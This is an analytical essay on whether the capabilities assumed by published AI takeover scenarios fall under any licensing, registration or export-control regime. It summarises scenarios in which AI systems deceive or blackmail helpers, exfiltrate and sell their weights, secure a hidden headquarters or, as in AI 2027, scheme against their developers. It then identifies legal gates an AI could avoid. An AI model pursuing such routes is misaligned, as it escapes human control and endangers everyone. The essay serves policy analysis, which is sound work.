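# Which Capabilities an AI Takeover Would Need Are Outside Any Licensing Regime

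## What counts as a licence, and when one matters

A takeover scenario is an account of how AI systems could gain lasting control over humanity against its will. Scenarios differ in the goals they assume the systems have and in how long the process takes, but they all need to include some way for the systems to act in the physical world, because software cannot move objects by itself. *AI and the Law* (2025), by the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales and recommends reforms, gives the example of AlphaGo, a program that beat professional players at the board game Go. AlphaGo chose its own moves, but a human had to put the pieces on the board. *How to Count AIs* (2026), by two law professors and a philosopher, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, argues that an AI system needs money and energy whatever its goal, and above all computing power, without which it cannot run.

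A capability is anything an AI system must be able to do or obtain for a takeover scenario to work. Renting a computer and paying a stranger to run an errand are both capabilities, and millions of people do them without asking permission. A licence, in the strict sense, is permission from a public authority to do something that would be unlawful without it, so an official can refuse before anything has happened. Much of what people loosely call licensing works differently, and the differences affect whether an AI system would ever face a check.

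### Five kinds of legal control

A driving licence is a familiar example of a licence held by the person who acts. The driver applies, an examiner tests him, and driving without the licence is an offence even if he arrives safely.

A provider licence belongs to the seller, and the customer needs none. The UK government plans to create one for knives. In November 2026 the Home Office announced in *World leading licensing scheme for knife sellers* that every business and private individual selling knives will need a licence. The law firm Lewis Silkin points out in *UK Government Confirms New Knife Licensing Scheme* (2026) that this includes shops selling everyday cutlery, and that selling without a licence would be a criminal offence. The scheme still needs legislation.

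Registration and reporting duties require people to give the state information, but usually not to get its approval. For example, founders who want limited liability for an English company must register it, disclose its directors and the people with significant control over it, and file accounts every year.

Customer identification, which the finance industry calls "know your customer" or KYC, means that the seller checks who the customer is, as when a bank clerk asks for a passport. The law requires banks to do this to tie transactions to identifiable people, so that investigators can detect fraud and money laundering. In other trades, a firm may check its customers voluntarily and can stop whenever it chooses.

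The law can also penalise people after the fact, through damages, fines, prosecution or seizure. For example, nobody needs a permit to play football in the garden, but whoever kicks the ball through a neighbour's window has to pay for the glass.

Licences, registrations and identity checks are *ex ante* gates, meaning that someone must pass them before acting. Penalties apply afterwards, or *ex post*, and whether they work better than gates is a separate question. A duty to report a sale doesn't fit neatly into either category, since the sale may go ahead whatever the report contains.

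One purchase can involve several of these controls. Suppose someone orders a dozen kitchen knives online once the British rules are all in force. The seller holds a licence and checks the buyer's age, which is a weaker check than establishing the buyer's identity. The seller also reports the order to the police, because the Crime and Policing Act 2026 requires retailers to report bulk online purchases. The threshold is six or more knives, according to IBTimes UK's *Licences for Knives?* (2026). If the buyer later stabs someone, the criminal law still applies. The buyer never applies for anything, so a headline about licences for knives is misleading if readers take it to mean that customers, rather than shops, need one. It is easy to make the same mistake about banking, where a heavily licensed firm serves customers who hold no licence.

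### Acting without legal personality

Only a legal person can hold a licence. The Law Commission describes legal personality as a bundle of rights and obligations, commonly including the ability to own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in one's own name. Humans and companies have it, but AI systems do not. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group on law and technology, took this as the premise of its statement on AI and private law. In the taskforce's view, an AI system cannot be legally responsible for harm, although the people and businesses using it can be. American agency law, which covers acting on someone else's behalf, also presupposes persons. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) quotes the leading definition, in which one person agrees to act on behalf of another person. Under that definition, software sold as an "AI agent"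 is not an agent in the legal sense.

An AI system cannot legally hold a licence or a bank account, which leaves it three ways to act. It can act for a person or company, its principal, and rely on the principal's accounts and permissions. It can work through a company, which is a legal person but has humans involved; Delaware, for instance, requires the directors of its corporations to be natural persons. Or it can use a false identity, which succeeds or fails depending on how well someone checks it.

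Software can still act without legal personality. Kolt describes Operator, an agent that OpenAI released in January 2025, which orders groceries and books flights by typing, clicking and scrolling in a browser much as a human would. A shop that sells to anyone with a working payment card has no reason to check whether the customer is a person. The lack of legal personality matters when somebody verifies an applicant or customer, and when a court needs a defendant after harm has occurred.

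Finding that defendant may be hard. An autonomous AI actor, meaning a system that works over long periods without a human directing or approving each step, can do things its principal never learns about. Arbel and colleagues add that AI systems can copy themselves, split, merge and vanish, so it may be difficult to tell even which system acted. They propose a new kind of company, owned by identifiable humans and run by AI systems. Each of the company's valid actions would carry a digital certificate traceable to its owners.

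Legislatures could also make AI systems legal persons. The Law Commission notes that temples in India and a river in New Zealand are already legal persons. The European Parliament raised the question of legal personality for robots in February 2017, but nothing further came of it. The Law Commission proposes no reform. It sees a case for giving AI systems legal personality, because that could fill gaps in liability, and a case against, because developers could use it to shield themselves from liability.

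### Critical paths and binding gates

A legal requirement can be enforced and expensive and still delay nothing. Suppose a family is building a house. The timber takes twelve weeks to arrive and the building permit takes eight, with both waits starting at the same time. Construction begins once the family has both, and takes another twenty weeks. The family moves in at week 32, and would do so even if the town abolished permits. The critical path is the chain of steps that determines the earliest date a goal can be reached, and here it consists of the timber delivery and construction.

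If the timber arrives in five weeks instead, the builders have to wait until week eight for the permit. The permit then delays the family's move by three weeks, from week 25 to week 28.

The family may still have another way to get a home. Suppose a factory-built cabin needs no permit and can be ready by week 25. The permit then delays the house without delaying when the family has a home. A route is one complete set of steps that reaches the goal, and a gate is binding if it stops or delays the goal because no ungated route is as fast. If the cabin took until week 26, the permit would bind, but even an outright refusal would delay the family by only one week.

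Takeover scenarios have many more steps than building a house, and nobody knows with any confidence how long those steps would take, but the same logic applies. Showing that a step requires a licence proves little until someone has compared the route that needs the licence with the fastest route that doesn't. That comparison needs a more formal test than the family's calendar.

The example also assumes that the family waits for its permit. If it starts building in week five without one, it loses no time unless an inspector stops the work.

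### Six questions, tried on a private investigator

Before anyone can tell whether a gate binds, they need to know what it covers. Six questions get most of the way:

1. Which act does the gate cover?
2. Who must hold the permission?
3. Above what threshold does the requirement begin?
4. What does the authority or seller verify: identity, purpose or competence?
5. In which countries does the requirement apply?
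6. What happens to someone who ignores it?

California's licence for private investigators is a good one to practise on, because it is ordinary and its rules are public.

A licence requirement depends first on what a person does. Section 7521 of the California Business and Professions Code covers anyone who, for any payment, goes into business or takes employment to investigate subjects including crimes, stolen property, the causes of fires and accidents, evidence for use in court, and a person's identity, habits, whereabouts, associations or character. A man who looks into his neighbour's past out of curiosity needs no licence, even if he learns exactly what an investigator would have learned, because he isn't doing it as a business or a job. Job titles make no difference in laws of this type. The Security Industry Authority, the UK's regulator of private security, warns guards in *The SIA: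 setting the record straight* that calling themselves "glass collectors" will not exempt them.

Section 7523 of the same Code forbids any "person" to engage in the business without a licence. The Code's 2007 text defines a person to include individuals, firms, companies, associations, organisations, partnerships and corporations, but does not list AI systems. If software did the investigating, whoever ran the business would presumably need the licence.

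The exemptions are wide. Section 7522, in its 2020 text, exempts lawyers doing legal work, banks, insurers, charities, and employees who investigate only their own employer's affairs and carry no deadly weapon. It also exempts anyone whose business is solely to get information about people or property from public records, which is the part of the trade that software can most easily take over. The UK has a similar exemption for employees. Security guards there need a licence when they work under a contract for services, but according to the Security Industry Authority's guidance, *Find out if you need an SIA licence*, staff employed directly by a company usually do not. The public inquiry into the Manchester Arena bombing found two CCTV operators doing the same job, one an outside contractor who needed a licence and the other an employee who did not. The inquiry's chair thought the distinction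 odd, according to the Home Office's *Manchester Arena Inquiry Monitored Recommendations 7 and 8* (2025), and the government has consulted on removing it.

The Californian licence has no threshold. The first paid case needs one as much as the hundredth.

The state verifies an applicant's identity, record and competence, but leaves the purpose of each investigation to the investigator and client. According to the Bureau of Security and Investigative Services' *Private Investigator License Factsheet*, applicants must be at least 18, give fingerprints for a criminal-record check by the state and the FBI, and pass a two-hour examination. They also need 6,000 hours of paid investigative experience, certified by an employer, or 4,000 hours with a law degree. Since July 2025, investigator and client have had to sign a written agreement describing the scope of the work, as the Bureau's *New Requirements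 for Private Investigators* (2025) explains, but this is a contract, not an application for permission. An investigator with an impeccable record can still take a client with terrible motives, because the licence was not designed to detect them.

Whether private investigators need a licence depends on where they work. The UK does not license them. On 30 June 2014 the government told Parliament that it expected to license private investigations in 2015, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Private Investigators* (2014). The Home Office's December 2025 table of security licences covers guards, doormen, CCTV operators and keyholders, but not investigators. In reply to a freedom-of-information request, published as *Questions regarding SIA regulation of private investigators*, the Security Industry Authority said that no regulation "has been proposed or implemented", without mentioning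 the 2014 plan.

In California, working as an investigator without a licence is a misdemeanour punishable by a $5,000 fine, up to a year in the county jail, or both. The same applies to a client who knowingly hires an unlicensed investigator. Falsely claiming to hold a licence carries a $10,000 fine and possible jail. Actual sentences can be far below the maximum, at least in the related trade of guarding in the UK. In November 2024, the owner of a Leicester security company was found working at a venue without the necessary licence. He pleaded guilty the following September, received a conditional discharge and paid £176 in costs and surcharge, according to the Security Industry Authority's *Unlicensed director of Leicester security company convicted*.

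The Manchester inquiry found that one security company at the arena was using unlicensed staff to check bags. Its own head of training had raised the breach and the regulator had confirmed that it was one, but the practice was still going on at the time of the attack. The licence was compulsory, and breaking the rule was a crime that could lead to prison, but nothing at the door prevented an unlicensed person from starting a shift. For anyone prepared to ignore it, a licence requirement of this kind only provides for punishment afterwards.

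## Listing what takeover scenarios need

The six questions work on any trade, but nobody can ask them about every trade, so a list of capabilities helps narrow the search. Published scenarios are a better source for that list than imagination, because readers can check each entry against the text and critics have often found the weak points already. People who list capabilities from imagination tend to include whatever they remember from films and the news.

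Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, lists tasks that bring power to whoever does them best: scientific research, business, military and political strategy, engineering, and persuasion. These are things a system might be good at, but licences apply to acts and purchases. To check takeover scenarios against licensing rules, we therefore need to go through each scenario step by step and list what the system must do or obtain.

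### From a story to a list

The method is to write down the story's causal steps, list what each step uses, and then remove the items one at a time to see whether the story still works. In a story about a family moving house, a hired van carries the furniture, two friends do the lifting and everybody eats pizza. The family needs some kind of vehicle. They could pay removal men instead of relying on friends, and the move would go ahead without the pizza.

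The same test gives each capability in a takeover scenario one of three marks. A capability is essential if the scenario fails without it, an option if the scenario allows another way of doing the same job, and unused if it plays no part or could be removed without a replacement. Noting who provides each capability also helps, because a company or government may willingly supply what an AI system would otherwise have to buy, earn or steal.

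### Scenarios in which AI systems gather resources themselves

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky (2022) imagines AI systems that can do anything a remote worker can, and that for some reason cooperate to overthrow humanity. He argues that they could win by numbers alone. In his example, training such a system takes 10^30 arithmetic operations and running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second. The computing power used for training could then run one copy for 10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds (about 300 million years), or several hundred million copies for a year each. He compares this number of copies to 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

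The copies earn money and buy or rent more hardware. Humans could still switch off the servers, so the systems need what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", a property where they can run servers and factories safely. They might use promises, deception or threats to get human allies to rent one for them. They might instead secretly use the servers of the company that runs them, or strike a deal with a government. The systems then build enough strength to defeat everyone else, through military equipment, control of other people's computers and machines, or something like a biological weapon.

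Almost everything listed here has a substitute. Allies can sign contracts, but AI systems could also make agreements themselves with anyone willing to deal with them, according to a footnote. Only computing power and a site safe from shutdown appear in every variant. Karnofsky also considers a world that deliberately keeps AI scarce, where a single system breaks into enough servers to run a few copies and grows from there. That version depends on computer intrusion, which is only one option in his main scenario.

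The AI system needs far less in an older story by Eliezer Yudkowsky. The story appears in *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms* (2014), a forum post seeking ideas for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI. The system learns to design proteins that do chosen jobs, and orders the matching DNA from a commercial laboratory. It gets one person to receive the parcel and mix the contents by paying, blackmailing or deceiving them. The mixture forms a crude molecular machine, which builds better ones until the system has nanotechnology, the ability to construct things molecule by molecule. Apart from a scientific breakthrough, the system needs a small sum of money, some ordinary equipment, custom DNA and one person's help.

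Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book written with Nate Soares. According to the forum post *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*, they argue in chapter 6 that an AI would win a confrontation with humanity and explore how in chapters 7 to 9. The book and the mail-order story share an author, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between either one and Karnofsky.

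An escaped AI system presumably starts without the money a takeover might need, but *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property* (Xu and Shulman, 2021) points out that the system is itself worth a great deal. If a company spent $1 trillion training a model and the model copied itself out, it could offer its weights, the numbers that make up the model, to a rival company. Xu and Shulman assume that a monopoly on the model would be worth one to three times the training cost, that competition would halve the profits, and that the rival would capture 10–50% of the market. They estimate that the weights would be worth between $50 billion and $1.5 trillion to the rival, although their assumptions give an upper figure of only $750 billion.

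One commenter replied that a second seller can cut profits by much more than half. Another objected to counting resources at all, because money and equipment can be stolen or turned against their owners. Neither objection means that the system must start from nothing. But a sale needs a company willing to buy a stolen model, so it is only one option.

### Scenarios in which people hand over the resources

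*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, to two alternative endings. In the one that leads to takeover, OpenBrain's AI systems automate AI research, and evidence emerges that one of them, Agent-4, is working against its makers. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using it. Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to be loyal to it, and Agent-5 becomes an adviser to members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders.

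In AI 2027, Agent-5 convinces the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, while Chinese AI systems tell Beijing the same about the United States. Both governments set up special economic zones, where AI acts as central planner and officials waive the usual red tape. Investors put in trillions of dollars, displaced workers arrive for the high salaries, and by the end of 2028 the factories produce a million robots a month. AI 2027 estimates that this robot economy would double in about a year even without outside trade. The two countries' AI systems later make a deal, and in 2030 their joint successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

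Requiring permits for factories in the zones would protect nobody in this story, because the governments that could insist on them want the factories built. The takeover also needs persuasion, but not extraordinary persuasion. According to AI 2027, the plot would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist.

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) doubts that a catastrophe would begin with a surprise attack. He expects companies and governments to use AI to pursue whatever they can measure. A police force might reduce reported crime by suppressing complaints, and people would find such problems increasingly hard to notice. Training may also produce systems that seek influence. At first, these systems would gain it by being useful, selling services and offering policy advice that looks reasonable.

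Eventually society would depend so heavily on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together, which a war, natural disaster or cyberattack might trigger. Christiano also describes a version without any visible disaster, in which military leaders give an order and nothing happens. He adds that systems could reach this position while operating legally, with institutions giving them the computing power and responsibility they need.

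Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence over society through incremental improvements in AI, even without a hostile system or a sudden jump in capability. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one such path, in which capable AI comes into wide use, displaces people from paid work and leaves them unable to afford basic necessities. Each step can be a lawful decision, such as a firm switching to a cheaper service.

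The list should cover gradual scenarios, although it is debatable whether they count as takeover. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, contrasts them with the conventional accounts in which AI systems rapidly seize control. But even if people agreed to every step, humanity could end up permanently without control and against its will. Leaving gradual scenarios out would also tilt the list towards things that AI systems have to buy or steal.

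### The scenarios compared

The table applies the three marks to every scenario above except the book's. "Supplied" means that people or institutions provide the capability willingly, for their own reasons. "More computing power" means more than the system starts with, since every AI system needs a computer to run on.

| Capability | Karnofsky | Mail-order DNA | *AI 2027* | Christiano | Kulveit and colleagues |
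|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More computing power | Essential | Unused | Essential, supplied | Essential, supplied | Essential, supplied |
| Writing software | Option | Essential | Essential | Option | Option |
| Computer intrusion | Option | Unused | Unused | Option | Unused |
| Persuasion | Option | Option | Essential | Option | Unused |
| Hired people and other helpers | Option | Essential | Essential, supplied | Unused | Unused |
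| Money and companies | Option | Essential | Essential, supplied | Option | Essential, supplied |
| Off-the-shelf hardware | Option | Essential | Option | Unused | Option |
| Biological or other weapons | Option | Essential, as custom DNA | Option | Option | Unused |
| Heavy industry | Option | Unused | Essential, supplied | Unused | Option |
| Authority from institutions | Option | Unused | Essential, supplied | Essential, supplied | Essential, supplied |

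Some of these marks are judgement calls. The mail-order story never mentions programming, for example, but designing proteins on a computer presumably requires it. A reader could also argue that Karnofsky's systems need money in practice, even though he describes ways to take over a company's servers without it.

No capability is essential in all five scenarios. Computing power is essential in all but one, which assumes the system is already clever enough to need no more. Weapons are essential only in the mail-order scenario, and heavy industry only in *AI 2027*. Three scenarios depend on authority, the last row, which would be easy to miss in a list made from imagination because it isn't something people buy.

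### Ways to get the list wrong

MIRI wanted scenarios other than the mail-order story, in which DNA suppliers are the obvious place to put a check. It asked what an AI system might do if it could not solve protein folding and had no laboratory to write to. One reader suggested that a system could gain resources by running a very successful business, slowly and within the law. Another replied that anti-monopoly law would limit such a company, and that a chief executive cannot make it do whatever he likes. Whether or not this route would work, it requires a company and customers but no DNA.

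A different reader complained that the request would produce only scary stories unless it specified the available technology and the system's needs and motives. Someone else agreed and offered a parody in which an AI of 1920 takes over the world by doing arithmetic over the telephone. Computers later made arithmetic easy for everyone, which didn't require a takeover. An advantage that looks decisive in a story may soon be available to everyone, so the list should include a scenario's assumptions about technology as well as its needs.

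Readers can also easily mistake a vivid detail for a requirement. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's safety team finds that an early system, Agent-2, might be able to break into servers, install copies of itself and survive outside the company. The takeover doesn't depend on this ability, because Agent-4 doesn't try to leave its data centre. People are going to trust it with more responsibility anyway.

The biological attack in the same story is dramatic, but it comes more than two years after December 2027, which was probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their future. The robot factories also come after that date, which makes them harder to classify. They count as essential because AI systems that still depended on human workers could hardly keep control permanently.

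The most serious mistake for policy is to leave out scenarios in which a government or company cooperates with the AI system, because this makes identity checks look more powerful than they are. For entries marked "supplied" in the table, the customer is a real company or government department with genuine papers and funds, so a seller could check its identity perfectly and still have no reason to refuse.

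### A critique of Karnofsky's scenario

*Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario* (2022), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, mainly criticises Karnofsky's account for leaving out geopolitics. Karnofsky uses 2036 as the year human-level AI arrives. America and China would probably compete fiercely for chips and territory long before then, and whichever side got human-level AI first might have a monopoly for only six months to two years. At 2021 prices, the 10^30 operations needed for training would cost about $10 trillion, a tenth of the world's annual output. The author notes that computing costs keep falling, but still expects governments to drive the project and pay much of the bill.

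The post also doubts that hundreds of millions of AI workers could be put to use quickly, because a new product has to go through physical design, manufacturing, trials and regulatory approval before anyone can sell it. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025), Scott Alexander, a co-author of that scenario, likewise reports that sceptics expect factory building times and regulations to slow automation. How much such delays would slow a takeover depends on which of these steps it would have to wait for.

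Managing a large workforce is another difficulty. A manager who suddenly received a million new staff would have to write job descriptions and build a hierarchy before most of them could do anything useful. The author thinks a thousand robots in a mine would be easier to organise than a thousand office workers, because office workers must do things in the right order and avoid getting in each other's way.

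The post itself offers several answers. Scientific research may divide neatly into separate tasks, more capable AI systems could supervise the others, and firms would have years of practice with weaker systems. A company with valuable inventions could raise money against them before it had anything to sell. The author finds an AI takeover plausible but doubts that it needs hundreds of millions of copies. Karnofsky's scarce-AI version, which begins with one system, supports that view, so the huge population in his main example should not be listed as a requirement.

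Adding geopolitics makes one step easier: acquiring an "AI headquarters". Governments that feared attack would have good reason to build AI sites that had their own power supplies and could withstand missile strikes. Such a site could later serve as the headquarters without any AI system having had to find an ally to rent it.

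## Checking software and computer intrusion

An AI system needs somebody willing to deal with it to rent a computer or send a courier, but it can write software or break into a network without anyone's agreement. Writing software was essential in two of the scenarios compared above, and intrusion in none. Anyone may legally write a program, but breaking into someone else's computer is a crime. Neither normally involves getting official approval first, and most of the exceptions concern companies that sell AI models or hacking tools.

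### Writing a program

Nobody needs a licence to write a computer program in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union. Regulators get involved when the program goes into something dangerous. A pacemaker manufacturer, for example, needs approval to sell the device, and the regulator examines its software along with the rest of it, but a hobbyist can write the same code at home without telling anyone.

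British governments have taken the same approach to AI. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) recounts how ministers told existing regulators to govern AI at the point of use and left the underlying technology alone. The government elected in 2024 promised to regulate the most advanced models themselves, but had not done so when the paper was written. The government's September 2026 AI update still listed no bill on the subject.

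In the United States, requiring a licence to publish software would also face a constitutional objection. During the 1990s the government required export licences for encryption software, including source code posted on the internet. A law professor challenged the rule, and in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The ruling doesn't make every restriction unlawful. It is less clear whether the protection extends to a model's weights, which programmers can't read for ideas as they can source code.

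### Building and releasing an AI model

Training the most capable models costs so much that only a few companies do it, so governments have few firms to regulate. The table applies the six questions to the main rules adopted by December 2026 and to one American order that the government has since lifted. It has no column for who must comply, because it is always the company that develops or offers the model.

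| Rule | Act covered | Threshold | What the authority examines | If a company ignores it | Kind of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Placing a general-purpose model on the EU market | Strictest duties usually start at 10^25 training operations | Documents, risk assessments and, if it chooses, the model | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Notification, with power to intervene |
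| California | Releasing a frontier model, and some internal use | 10^26 operations; strictest duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | Incident reports and summaries of internal risks | Up to $1 million per violation | Publication and reporting |
| New York, from January 2027 | Developing or releasing a frontier model | As in California | Registration details and incident reports | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Registration and reporting |
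| White House accord | Training and deploying models | Six signatory companies | Nothing | No penalty | Voluntary promise |
| China | Offering generative AI to the public in mainland China | Services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people | Test results, training data and content filters | Warning, correction order or suspension | Filing, close to approval |
| US letter to Anthropic, June 2026 | Giving any foreign national access, anywhere | Two named models | Safeguards against misuse | Penalties under export law | Licence |

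The EU's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model passing 10^25 training operations, or of learning that it will, but can release the model without waiting for a reply. The company must also test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents, run its own evaluation and tell the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These powers are considerable, but they depend on an official noticing a problem and acting on it.

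California relies mainly on public disclosure. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks, and a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act is similar, but sets a 72-hour deadline and also requires developers to register. Illinois also has a frontier AI law. Under the Californian and New York acts, a company that has published and filed the required documents can go ahead even if their contents are alarming.

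On 29 September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed a one-page accord with President Trump. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), the companies agreed to monitor their models during training and deployment, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) also describes the accord's other two layers of oversight, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism.

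The accord now has deadlines. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House task force on AI wants the auditors hired by 31 December 2026. The board committees are due to meet by the end of January, according to *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026). A company that misses a deadline breaks a promise but can still train and release whatever it likes.

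Among the standing regimes, China's filing rules come closest to a licence. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company offering a generative AI service that could sway public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. Although this is formally only a filing, companies generally wait for the regulator to accept it before they launch, so the regulator can in effect refuse permission by not accepting it.

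Under the technical standard behind the Chinese assessment, companies are to test a model's answers using a bank of at least 2,000 questions. The standard concentrates on illegal content, such as incitement to subvert the state. A model could answer all the questions acceptably and still work against its developer when it had the chance. The measures also exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China.

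### An American licence that lasted eighteen days

For a short time in 2026 the United States had a stricter control than China's. On 12 June, days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department told the company by private letter that it needed permission before letting any foreign national use them. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Anthropic disabled both models. The requirement applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, who lost access. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* calls it the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

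The Commerce Department worried that people could bypass the safeguards that limit what Fable 5 will do in cybersecurity. Anthropic considered the weakness narrow and said that other public models could do the same things. On 26 June the department let selected American companies and agencies use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the remaining restrictions on both models. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as writing that his staff had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

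As far as the public record shows, OpenAI never received such a letter. But when it launched GPT-5.6 in the same period, the government asked it to release the model first only to partners the administration had approved, and it did. This worked much like a licence, although OpenAI could in theory have declined. The company said the arrangement should not become the long-term default.

The legal basis for the June letter is doubtful. Under US export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as exporting it, but only if the technology is "released." According to an essay published by the Harvard Law Review, a chatbot's user receives the model's outputs, while the letter restricted the models themselves without saying which outputs were controlled. The essay also cites the position of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export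 controls at the Commerce Department, that potential access alone is not a release.

The episode does show that a licence requirement can take effect at once when the company complies. Anthropic withdrew two commercially important models without waiting for a court. But the letter controlled who could use the models, and Anthropic still had them. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 works against its makers from inside their own data centre, where they allow it to run. A rule about foreign customers would have reduced the company's revenue but would not have stopped Agent-4 from running there.

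### The control on model weights

An earlier export control dealt more directly with the problem of a model leaving its developer. In January 2025 BIS created a category of controlled item, 4E091, for the weights of advanced AI models. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the threshold was 10^26 training operations, and a company needed a licence to export such weights anywhere in the world. The control applied only to closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, so developers could still publish a model's weights for anyone to download.

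The control on model weights was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with. That month, the official in charge of BIS told his enforcement staff not to enforce the rule, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. BIS did not formally remove it until November 2026, in a rule mainly about foreign companies' remote access to American chips. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) gives 19 November as the effective date and lists the control on model weights among the deletions. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) also treats the AI Diffusion Rule as formally rescinded.

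If the control had survived, it would have covered one of the routes described earlier, in which a model copies itself out and offers its weights to a rival company. The sale would have needed a licence if the rival was foreign, but not if both companies were American and no foreign national was involved. Even where a licence was required, the rule could have stopped a copy from leaving only if someone checked the transfer. For weights sent over the internet, that would most likely be the developer's own security team, which has strong reason to stop the copy whether or not the law requires a licence.

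### What remains without a gate

By early December 2026, Congress had not enacted any law requiring AI developers to seek permission. Hashim and colleagues count three serious bills, one of which would require approval before release. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers were still reworking one bill and outlining another after the midterm elections. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) warns that divided government leaves the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Trump has objected to anything that might hinder the industry, and Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) expects legislation to be hard to pass.

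Existing rules mostly apply to a new model or its release. Karnofsky's example model takes 10^30 operations to train, which is 10,000 times California's threshold and 100,000 times the EU's, so its developer would fall under both laws if it did business in both places. But running the hundreds of millions of copies in his example requires no new training, and neither law limits how many copies a company may run.

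Developers' internal use of their own models gets even less attention. The preamble to the EU AI Act excludes models that a company uses only for internal processes, provided they are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. California goes further by requiring large developers to send the state summaries, every three months by default, of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. The decisive event in *AI 2027* is one AI system designing its successor inside a laboratory. A California official might read a summary of the risk some weeks later but could not have blocked the work, because the developer did not need permission.

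### Breaking into computers

Unauthorised access to a computer is an offence under the Computer Misuse Act 1990 in the UK and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in the United States, and most other countries have similar laws. Authorisation comes from the computer's owner, usually a private person or firm, so a security tester may attack a company's network if the company agrees.

Public authorities sometimes authorise their own agencies to break into computers. British police and intelligence officers, for example, can obtain warrants to interfere with equipment under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. Members of the public cannot apply for these warrants, so an AI system that breaks into a server has not bypassed a licensing process. Passwords, software updates and alert administrators might slow it down, but stricter licensing rules would not.

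Governments nevertheless require permits for some peripheral parts of the trade. The oldest requirement is an export control. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, 42 countries agree on lists of weapons and sensitive technology whose export they control, and each writes the lists into its own law. In 2013 they added tools for building, controlling or delivering "intrusion software", meaning software that defeats a computer's protections to take data or change how the machine works.

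The control covers the tools that produce and direct intrusion software, but not the intrusion software itself. Security researchers still complained that it would stop them warning foreign colleagues about flaws, and in 2017 the members exempted technology shared to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to attacks. Software already in the public domain is also exempt. The exporter needs the licence, and is usually a company that sells surveillance or hacking products to foreign police forces. An AI system that writes its own tools and uses them in the same country exports nothing. One that sends them to a server abroad may well be exporting, but networks don't check for a licence before transmitting a file.

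Since April 2022, Singapore has required anyone who provides penetration testing, which means attacking customers' systems with their consent to find weaknesses, to hold a licence from its Cyber Security Agency. Anyone who monitors customers' networks for attacks also needs one. Both rules apply to foreign firms serving customers in Singapore. The agency checks whether the applicant, or the people running the business, are fit and proper. Providing either service without a licence can bring a fine of up to S$50,000, up to two years in prison, or both.

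Singapore's licence for security testers resembles California's licence for private investigators, including its gaps. A company's staff may test their own employer's systems without a licence. The licence does not determine whether an attack is lawful, since a licensed tester who attacks a stranger commits the same offence as anyone else. The scheme regulates a business, so it does not cover an intruder with no customers. It might matter to an AI system selling security consulting in Singapore, but the system could choose another country or another line of work.

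The Pall Mall Process, which Britain and France launched in 2024, covers companies that sell hacking tools and services to governments and others. More than twenty states have backed its 2025 code of practice, a voluntary code for using such tools responsibly and controlling the market through national laws. The code creates no licence. Even if every signatory followed it, it would affect an AI system only if the system planned to buy hacking tools, and the scenarios that include intrusion assume that the system can do the hacking itself.

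### Developers as gatekeepers

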